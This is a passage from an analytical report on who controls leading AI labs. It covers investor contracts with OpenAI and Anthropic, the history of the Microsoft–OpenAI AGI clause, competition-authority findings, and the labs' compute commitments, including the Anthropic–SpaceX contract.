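There is no documented case at any of the three companies of a research leader blocking a decision by the controlling owner. DeepMind's founders came closest, before they sold the company. While Hassabis could still refuse Google's money, Google accepted conditions that it would probably not have offered an employee. MPower's lenders had also bargained while they could still refuse a deal.

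An owner may also give way privately, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. If Hassabis thought a product was unsafe and talked Pichai out of releasing it, its absence would look like an ordinary business decision. So the lack of a public veto is good evidence about open conflicts but much weaker evidence about everyday influence.

Google deferred to its researchers for long periods. It kept paying for DeepMind while the lab had no income. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis had enough freedom to secretly build a hedge fund inside the lab to try to beat the mathematician and investor Jim Simons. He also led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that an owner who knows less than the experts will defer to them in this way. After ChatGPT, Google had a more definite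 idea of what it wanted from its researchers.

Researchers can also hurt a lab when its owner overrules them. In August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and people at Google told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. Several leading researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left for rival labs.

Musk's case is more striking because he has the most votes, 86%. In the same month, SpaceX closed its purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion, or about a quarter of xAI's value in February. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report summarised in Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026). He also had computing capacity to spare, since SpaceX was renting some to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His votes let him close a team or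 buy a company quickly, but he still has to find people who can build a better model.

This limits what owners can achieve but gives researchers no say in owners' goals. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, seems to have made the same distinction. In August he and three senior colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for scientific research. He told *The New York Times* that the company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing. It can no longer dismiss Dean as his employer, so any control over his work will have to come from the terms of those deals.

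## What investors obtain by contract instead of votes

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of them can elect a director of either lab. They obtained other rights by contract, including early notice of important decisions, a share of the lab's sales and licences to use its models. Microsoft's contracts gave it considerable influence over how OpenAI sold its technology. There is little evidence that any of the three decided what the researchers built.

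The companies keep most of these contracts confidential, but two competition authorities have read them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the three investors and two labs to hand over their agreements and related internal documents. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff found. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the same three partnerships and published its decisions in 2024 and 2025.

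### Why an investor might not want votes

Buying voting shares in another company can lead to regulatory review. The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before certain large mergers and acquisitions of assets or voting shares, so an investor can usually buy non-voting stock without filing. US authorities can still investigate the purchase later. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives an investor enough influence over a company's policy, even if the investor has no votes.

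In December 2023, Microsoft obtained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board, who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating the partnership. According to the FTC, Microsoft expected to keep receiving information from OpenAI, so it probably lost little by leaving.

Votes can also complicate an investor's accounts. A company that controls another normally combines the other's revenue, costs and debts with its own. An investor with significant influence but no control reports its share of the other company's profit or loss. Accountants usually presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes. If a lab loses $10 billion in a year, an investor with a 30% stake and significant influence reports $3 billion of the loss. If the same stake is in non-voting stock and the investor has no other influence,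 it reports only changes in the stake's value. Contract rights can also amount to significant influence, so an investor without votes may still have to report its share of the loss.

The strongest reason to want a contract is access to the technology, because a share carries no right to use a company's models, whether or not it has a vote. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in an early internal email that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a mere source of processors. The FTC found that one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. According to another document, a company that waited for its own models to mature might miss the chance to learn how to build and run such systems.

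A licence also improves the investor's position if the relationship breaks down. In Hart and Moore's terms, an investor with a licence is somewhere between a customer and an owner, because it can keep using the models without the people who made them. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computers and data to continue the work alone. That was probably optimistic, since a legal right to a method is worth much less without someone who knows how to make it work.

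Some investors may have had no choice. If a lab's founders refuse to sell votes, an investor who wants access to the models has to ask for contractual rights instead.

### How the instruments work

An investor can pay in stages. Amazon put $1.25 billion into Anthropic in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). An investor paying in stages can ask for new terms before the next payment, but it has leverage only while the lab expects to need the money and cannot get it elsewhere. SoftBank kept similar leverage over OpenAI by reserving the right to halve its $40 billion investment.

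Amazon made its first $4 billion investment through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares in certain circumstances. An investor who lends $1 billion and can convert the loan at $50 a share would get stock worth $2 billion if the shares rose to $100. If the lab failed before the loan converted, the investor would still be a creditor, with a claim on what was left before shareholders. MPower's lenders could also convert their debt into shares, and they obtained a majority of the board along with that option. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting stock, so they offered some of the same financial protection without a way onto the board.

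Consultation rights let an investor advise managers, who can ignore the advice. At least one of the three partnerships also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. An investor who hears about a plan early can object before the lab has spent much on it, or remind managers that they may need its money in the next funding round. The FTC found that investors had used these rights to different degrees.

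A shared director can pass on similar information. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in 2023. As with the interlocking directorates that Mizruchi studied, the link alone does not establish control.

An exclusivity clause limits whom else the lab can work with, while a parity clause stops it from treating others better than the partner. One cloud company sought parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and even the commissions paid to the lab's salespeople. At least one contract effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model itself before offering it on the partner's cloud. It also prevented the lab from keeping substantially better models for its own customers. These terms determine when and where a finished model goes on sale, but they do not specify what researchers build.

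A licence can cover only finished models or also the code and methods behind them. According to the FTC, more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One of the five companies called staff working inside the partner's teams "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers at OpenAI over three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

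An investor that places engineers at a lab could weaken the researchers' bargaining power more than it could with voting rights. If those engineers learn how the lab trains its models, the investor depends less on the lab's researchers, who lose some of the power that Rajan and Zingales attribute to access.

A revenue share pays the investor a percentage of the lab's sales. At 20%, a lab with $10 billion in sales pays $2 billion, even in a year when it loses money. A shareholder has no such assurance, since a board can decide not to pay a dividend.

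Some large companies have gone further and obtained a lab's technology and leading staff without buying the lab. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024. Inflection's chief executive, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division and reported to Nadella. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found Character.AI. These deals show how much the buyers valued particular experts, but the experts who accepted became employees of another company with its own owners.

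The FTC's evidence on all these instruments has limits. Its staff had to protect business secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term without naming the partnership. The companies supplied information only up to September 2024. The report covers three partnerships and does not assess whether they broke the law or harmed competition.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report because it explained how the partnerships worked. But he objected to its section on future risks, such as labs becoming unable to change cloud suppliers or rivals losing access to computing. He called the section speculation based on a quick, narrow study and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

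Ferguson's objection is a fair criticism of the staff's predictions, but it does not affect their description of the contracts. The objection also looks stronger in hindsight, at least for OpenAI. The staff worried that exclusive terms could tie OpenAI to Microsoft, but fifteen months later Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

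Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its plan to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 2019 contract defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans. The contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

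Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover a system that met this definition. The clause presumably protected OpenAI's mission, because a charity that had promised to share AGI with everyone could hardly give one company the rights to it. OpenAI seems to have had the power to decide for itself when it had built AGI. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft later jointly announced outside verification of that decision as something new.

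OpenAI had the unusual power to end its investor's access to new technology by judging that its own research had reached AGI, and its directors would have needed their researchers' advice to make that judgment. But the arrangement shared a weakness with DeepMind's agreement with Google, since both depended on someone deciding that AGI existed. Microsoft probably gave up little that it valued in 2019. GeekWire reports that Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

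Microsoft also had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, but never used it, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The 2023 agreements, in which Microsoft invested another $10 billion, did not include this right. By then Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from OpenAI's own rights to use it and exceptions that included AGI. OpenAI also had to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft's willingness to invest more while giving up the right to a board seat suggests that it valued access at least as much as votes.

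(During the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer said that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. The CMA had examined the contracts and found that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to it.)

The 2023 agreement also made AGI harder to declare. According to a summary quoted by Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that under a new test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

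Microsoft set a target return of $92 billion in planning documents from early 2023, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Under the profit test, Microsoft would lose its claim to new technology only when OpenAI could afford to pay investors roughly what they had been promised. The target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, before an adjustment for inflation, and would reach about $191 billion after four increases. If the AGI test followed these entitlements, its threshold would have risen too.

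A profit test is a strange way to recognise intelligence, because a narrow system that sold extremely well could pass it and a scientifically remarkable one with few customers could fail. The test suited Microsoft better than the 2019 definition, because Microsoft could challenge OpenAI's profit forecasts even with little insight into its research. OpenAI might still have made the declaration, but its researchers' opinion would have counted for much less.

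OpenAI could not easily have used the clause against Microsoft's wishes, because Microsoft would have had good reason to sue and OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's computers during the lawsuit. The threat of a declaration was more useful as leverage in negotiations, which resumed when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

### What each side gave up

OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It had already complained to the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain influence over other matters. The CMA redacted Microsoft's relevant right but described it as a type of investor protection. Even a narrow protection can therefore be valuable when a lab needs the investor's agreement to a major change.

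In October 2025, Microsoft agreed to support OpenAI's restructuring and received about 27% of the new corporation, worth roughly $135 billion. The deal extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. For the first time in the companies' published terms, the licence included models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power.

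OpenAI gave up the right to end Microsoft's access to its models by declaring AGI. In return, it could develop some products with other companies and release certain models with open weights, which anyone can download. Microsoft also gave up any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing as well, but OpenAI promised to buy more from Microsoft's Azure.

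A declaration of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, if that had not already expired in 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the experts or explain who would choose them, so it was unclear how independent they would be.

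In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. They also confirmed Microsoft's exclusive licence. Two months later they revised both arrangements.

Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI still normally releases its products first on Azure, but it can sell them all through any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents this saving as Microsoft's compensation for losing exclusivity.

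OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so it can no longer end the payments by reaching AGI. The rate is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news article, and total payments are capped. Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in sales.

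Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any force. His reading is reasonable because, under the published terms, a declaration of AGI no longer affects the payments or the licence.

| Agreement | Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | What happens to Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI, apparently alone | They do not cover AGI |
| January 2023 | Apparently OpenAI, under a reported test of about $100 billion in profits | They do not cover AGI |
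| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Exclusivity and the revenue share end, but the licence to models and products continues to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to decide | The revenue share runs through 2030 or to its cap, and the licence through 2032 |

OpenAI's experts lost a formal power that depended on their judgment. A profit forecast replaced that judgment first, then an outside panel did, and finally the companies made the power irrelevant. But OpenAI gave up that power in deals that also brought it the restructuring, new commercial partners and a limit on its payments, and Microsoft made significant concessions too. By 2026 OpenAI had many more sources of money and computing than in 2019, and it used its stronger position to ask for commercial freedom.

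These gains do not replace a protection that the mission lost. If OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032, one of the world's largest companies will have a licence to use it, which the original clause would have prevented. But OpenAI's researchers can now say honestly whether they think a model is AGI without putting billions of dollars at stake.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic's early contracts gave its investors less. The CMA found that Amazon could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise its own concerns. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider and promised to offer its future models on Amazon's platform, but neither arrangement was exclusive. Amazon could also use the models in its own services.

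A separate summary of the decision, also titled *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, describes another right that is redacted in the full version. If anyone proposed to take control of Anthropic, Amazon was entitled to notice and time to make a counteroffer. This right did not let Amazon block a sale, but it could discourage a rival, who might not want to spend months preparing an offer that Amazon could then beat.

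Google had bought non-voting shares and held convertible notes, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It supplied computing to Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its own cloud, again without exclusivity. Google also had rights that its shareholding did not reveal, including one to consult managers on significant issues. These were in a private side letter from October 2022, which the companies later revised. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

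| | Microsoft and OpenAI, early 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, 2024 | Google and Anthropic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of investment | Capped claim on profits | Notes convertible into non-voting stock | Non-voting stock and notes convertible into it |
| Access to the models | Exclusive licence, with exceptions including AGI | Non-exclusive licence for Amazon's services | Non-exclusive right to distribute them |
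| Access to managers | Regular contact between senior decision-makers | Right to consult, advise and raise concerns | Right to consult and advise |
| UK finding | High degree of material influence, but no control | No conclusion on influence | No material influence |

Having two large investors probably protected Anthropic better than any single contract clause did. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing and both develop their own models, so Anthropic could turn to one if the other asked for too much. The CMA noted that other investors had consultation rights that were the same as Google's or similar, and that their interests might differ from Google's.

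### Influence without control

British merger law separates three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, which means that an investor can significantly affect a company's policy, including its commercial strategy and its behaviour in the market. The next is de facto control, which means that the investor can determine that policy without owning a majority. The highest is a controlling interest, which is usually a majority of the votes.

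This distinction is close to the one Herman draws between constraining a company and controlling it, because a partner that can block a particular deal cannot necessarily choose what the lab does instead.

The CMA concluded that Google did not even have material influence over Anthropic. Internal documents showed that the companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical work, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its strategy. Anthropic also had other suppliers, investors and ways to reach customers.

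The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, although people sometimes cite its Amazon decision as finding that Amazon, too, had none. The CMA lacked the power to review the deal because Anthropic's annual UK turnover was no more than £70 million and it found no market in which the two companies had a combined share of at least 25%.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was much stronger. The CMA found that Microsoft brought OpenAI's plans into line with its own interests by using its licence, its supply of computing and its position as the largest funder. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. It is hard to tell how far Microsoft was responsible because the CMA redacted much of its evidence. The other company apparently built its product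 with OpenAI's technology anyway.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI also had clear limits. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed for Microsoft's customers, added features for Google Drive, and raised money from new investors. In March 2025 the CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but did not control OpenAI.

The companies' internal documents are better evidence than what they told the CMA, because both companies had reasons to slant their answers. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. By September 2024, when it wanted looser terms, it was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019, but this admission carried little risk, because the CMA could no longer review influence that old and could act only if Microsoft had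 since gained de facto control.

The decision also leaves open whether Microsoft had control earlier. The CMA had opened its investigation after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, and it was still collecting evidence when the companies loosened their agreement in January 2025. The CMA judged the partnership in its new form and gave those changes particular weight, so it might have reached a different answer a year earlier.

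Even when Microsoft's influence was strong, its contracts affected OpenAI's sales and partnerships much more than its research. The CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft could still affect those choices indirectly because, until January 2025, it was the exclusive supplier of the computers OpenAI needed to train large models.

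## Dependence on compute suppliers

Training a leading AI model can take hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and serving it to customers takes more. Anthropic and OpenAI own very few of these processors and rent most of their computing capacity, or compute, from a small group of companies that includes several of their investors and competitors. None of these suppliers can vote out a lab's chief executive, but a lab without compute cannot serve customers or train its next model.

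### Why compute is scarce

New data-centre capacity takes years to build because it needs a site, enough electricity, buildings and chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 20-year lease that Anthropic signed in July 2026 for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power it can use. The owner, TeraWulf, will deliver that capacity between late 2027 and early 2028. Few companies can finance projects of this size, and even fewer design the chips. Nvidia is the largest seller, while Google and Amazon have designed their own, called TPUs and Trainium.

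A lab must therefore order compute long before it knows how much it will need. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that if Anthropic orders too little, customers go to its competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, in which it grows more slowly than it expects.

That caution hurt Anthropic a few months later. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold and it ran badly short of compute, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May it rented capacity from SpaceX, although Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

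### What Anthropic has promised to buy

A compute commitment is a lab's contract to buy a stated amount of capacity. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, total $900.9 billion, according to a November prospectus amendment cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of this to fall due in the year to September 2027, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

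People also quote much smaller totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed $417 billion of future leases. Mowshowitz put all the commitments in the same document at roughly $800 billion. The difference is probably Anthropic's commitments under cloud contracts that are not leases, because adding the four largest of these to the leases gives almost the same total.

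| Commitment, October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future leases | $417.0 billion |
| SpaceX, at most | $120.5 billion |
| Google, at least | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon, at least | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft, at least | $44.9 billion |
| Total | $806.9 billion |

Sean (2026) gives the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic raised its Google minimum to $121.3 billion within a week of the first filing. That change explains about $7 billion of the increase to $900.9 billion, and the rest is presumably from smaller contracts and new ones.

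*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reaches a third total by adding $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031 to $417 billion of leases. According to Sean, the added capacity figure is an estimate for additional Google TPUs, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Forlini dates the leases to December 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which found only $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June 2026. The larger figure more likely includes leases signed over the summer.

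All four companies in the table develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and Google and Amazon are also among its largest shareholders. Anthropic has smaller or more specialised suppliers too, including the chip companies Broadcom and AMD and the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale.

Some of this capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments either allow one side to withdraw or depend on conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise money. For instance, $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract with Anthropic ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a building.

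### What OpenAI has promised to buy

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so most of what outsiders know comes from its suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts in mid-November. The Chinese news report *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) gives the research firm Bernstein's figures for the main contracts.

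| Supplier to OpenAI | Size | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Usually five to eight years; part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme |
| Microsoft | About $250 billion | Usually five to eight years; promised in the October 2025 restructuring |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Usually five to eight years |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | A ceiling, so OpenAI may buy less |
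| TensorWave | 457 megawatts | AMD chips for six years |
| Google | No published total | OpenAI plans to buy TPUs |

The TensorWave contract dates from November 2026 (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), and OpenAI announced its plan to buy TPUs in October (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

OpenAI has also dealt directly with chip designers. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply 6 gigawatts of chips, and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installed the chips and AMD met other targets. Adding these deals to the table could count the same chips twice, because OpenAI may rent them through a company such as Oracle or TensorWave.

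Bernstein estimates that all of OpenAI's disclosed contracts would lead to $614 billion of spending by 2030, and that annual spending would peak at $184 billion in 2031. Late data centres or cancelled projects would reduce both figures. AIStockWire could find no cancellation terms for most of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could avoid paying if its revenue fell short of expectations.

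### Investments that return as cloud revenue

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company now owns $10 billion of shares and reports $10 billion in additional sales. If the compute costs it $6 billion to provide, it has in effect paid $6 billion for the shares. The lab has received compute from one supplier instead of money it could have spent anywhere.

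OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft worked partly like this. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of leaked accounts. The payments were more than OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion, so it needed investors' money to buy compute from one of its investors. They were also more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested by 2023, though Microsoft had to spend a good deal to provide the service.

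Critics call such spending circular because an investor can use it to create demand for its own product. That description fits Anthropic less well, since it took in $17.0 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its suppliers are among those customers, but the spending would be mainly circular only if they accounted for a large part of Anthropic's sales.

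Suppliers also lend to the labs. Amazon has offered Anthropic a line of credit that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute. When Anthropic borrows, Amazon receives convertible notes, or common stock now that Anthropic has gone public. Releasing the credit in stages is a sensible precaution for Amazon because it avoids financing capacity that does not exist. But if Amazon delivers late, Anthropic must wait for both the compute and the credit that might have helped it rent a substitute.

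A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom also supports Anthropic by guaranteeing $29 billion of that debt. Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them in advance, but it now depends on the lenders' confidence as well as on the companies that make and run the chips.

### How suppliers can put pressure on a lab

When chips are short, a supplier decides who gets them first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX faced this choice in the summer of 2026, when it had to deliver capacity to Google by the end of September. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, it was already renting out parts of both its clusters to Anthropic and said it needed many more chips itself. If SpaceX missed the date by more than a month, Google could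 cancel or take fewer chips at a lower price, but neither option would supply the missing chips.

An exclusive contract gives a supplier more power because the lab can't buy compute elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier until January 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an exclusive supplier now, but a minimum spending commitment can have a similar effect. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay Amazon any shortfall. Threatening to switch suppliers would therefore achieve little until Anthropic had spent the minimum.

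Long contracts protect labs too. Once Amazon and Anthropic have settled the price and quantity for ten years, Amazon cannot easily demand more money halfway through. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A supplier can still apply less obvious pressure, such as giving its own researchers the best new chips or taking longer than necessary to fix a fault.

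Switching suppliers is also harder when a lab has written its software for one maker's chips. Each design divides up calculations, stores data and connects to other chips in its own way, so engineers who move a training run from Nvidia's processors to Google's TPUs have to rewrite the most demanding parts of the code, tune them for speed and check that the model still learns properly. Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which weakens any threat by one of those suppliers. Even so, Parekh reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments, over two-fifths of the total, involve TPUs. Oracle has become the first large cloud company besides Google to offer TPUs, so labs will have a choice of cloud provider, but Google still controls the chips' design.

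Suppliers also learn about their customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use this to compete with it. Suppliers can learn a lot without reading a customer's secret code. A sudden order for thousands of connected processors suggests that a large training run is coming, and a rise in everyday use shows that a product is selling.

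Suppliers influence a lab's plans even when they do nothing, because the lab has to pay them. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while most of its compute bills are fixed. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months at its researchers' request, about $35 billion of commitments would still fall due while that model earned nothing.

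Anthropic could afford such a delay today. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its stock offering raised more than $110 billion in November. But the schedule implies payments of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, well above its present revenue. If growth slows, anyone arguing for a delay will have to explain how the company can pay for it.

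### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the clearest case in which either side could use hold-up against the other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). After an initial period, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to Parameter, Musk said SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight, but would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

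In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said he expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow data centre construction. If compute then became scarce, he said, SpaceX could use the clause to cancel the contract and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap (凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026).

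The strength of Anthropic's and SpaceX's threats to leave depends on what each would lose if they parted. Anthropic has not published what an emergency move would cost, so we assume $3 billion to $5 billion, including engineering work, interrupted service and a higher price for replacement capacity. SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion for every month its processors stood idle, ignoring savings on electricity.

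| Months before SpaceX finds another use | SpaceX's lost rent | Anthropic's assumed loss | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $3–5 billion | Anthropic |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $3–5 billion | Anthropic |
| 3 | $3.75 billion | $3–5 billion | Too close to call |
| 6 | $7.5 billion | $3–5 billion | SpaceX |

Bargaining power shifts from SpaceX to Anthropic somewhere between 2.4 and 4 idle months. SpaceX could start looking for a new customer as soon as either side gave notice, which would give it about three more months. If it expected to find one within five months of the notice, it could threaten Anthropic quite credibly. If it expected to need eight months, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a discount. Anthropic could also use the notice period to prepare its move, and each completed step would weaken SpaceX's threat.

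The cost of moving also limits what SpaceX could demand. With two years left on the contract, a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion from moving equals $125 million to $208 million a month, or 10% to 17% of the rent. Anthropic would be better off moving than paying a rent increase larger than that. Doubling the rent would cost it $30 billion over those two years.

Palihapitiya's scenario therefore requires a general shortage of compute as well as hold-up. SpaceX could double or triple the price only if other suppliers were also charging far more or had nothing to rent, and then any supplier on a short contract could raise its price. If Anthropic could find no replacement, it would keep losing money until it found one. In the third quarter it took in about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. At that average rate, going a month without compute that rents for $1.25 billion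 would cost it about $2.1 billion in sales and save it $1.25 billion in rent, a net loss of about $0.9 billion. Some of the customers it turned away would probably not come back.

The companies have since enlarged the contract and pushed back the earliest date it can end. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods of the two agreements end, one in January 2027 and the other in March (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The first agreement could therefore end in early April and the second by the end of May.

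At the new rate, each idle month would cost SpaceX two and a half times as much. Anthropic would not have to redo all its engineering for each additional processor, which by itself would make its loss grow more slowly than the rent. But two and a half times as much replacement capacity might be very hard to find at short notice, and that could easily matter more than the engineering.

SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It was explaining why it did not have to file the contract as one on which its business substantially depended, so it had a reason to play down its dependence. In the third quarter, a single unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

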